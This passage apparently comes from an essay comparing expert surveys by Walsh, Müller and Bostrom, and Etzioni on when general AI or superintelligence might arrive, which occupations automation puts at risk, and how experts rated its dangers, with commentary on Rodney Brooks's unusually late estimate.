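The two groups of experts hardly differed, though the roboticists gave a slightly earlier date for a 10 per cent chance. The dates after 2100 are the least reliable, because the form's only choices beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never". Walsh must have made some assumption to turn those answers into a year.

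Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations automation would put at risk within two decades. Roboticists chose 29 on average, AI researchers 31 and website readers 36.5, and the difference between the two expert groups was small enough to be due to chance. Goldberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal the same year that most computer scientists agreed that predictions about robots stealing jobs were "greatly exaggerated" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?*, 2017). That does not fit well with Walsh's survey, in which the experts were more cautious than the public but still thought that over 40 per cent of the listed occupations were at risk.

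Walsh did not ask whether advanced AI would be dangerous, but Müller and Bostrom did in a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That figure combines several groups of experts, and Walsh notes that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on general AI, whose members tended to expect it early. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also covered the social effects of advanced AI, but surveyed only researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences.

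Brooks took part in another survey, which Walsh describes. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, asked 193 Fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, which has proved right. Among those who replied, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but he had not asked about the danger, and a person who expects superintelligence in 40 years may be very worried about it.

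Both surveys that included roboticists predate ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed a lot since. They still show how unusual Brooks was at the time in giving 2200 as his date for an even chance of general AI. Walsh's question was not identical, but the typical roboticist who answered it gave 2065 as the date for an even chance.
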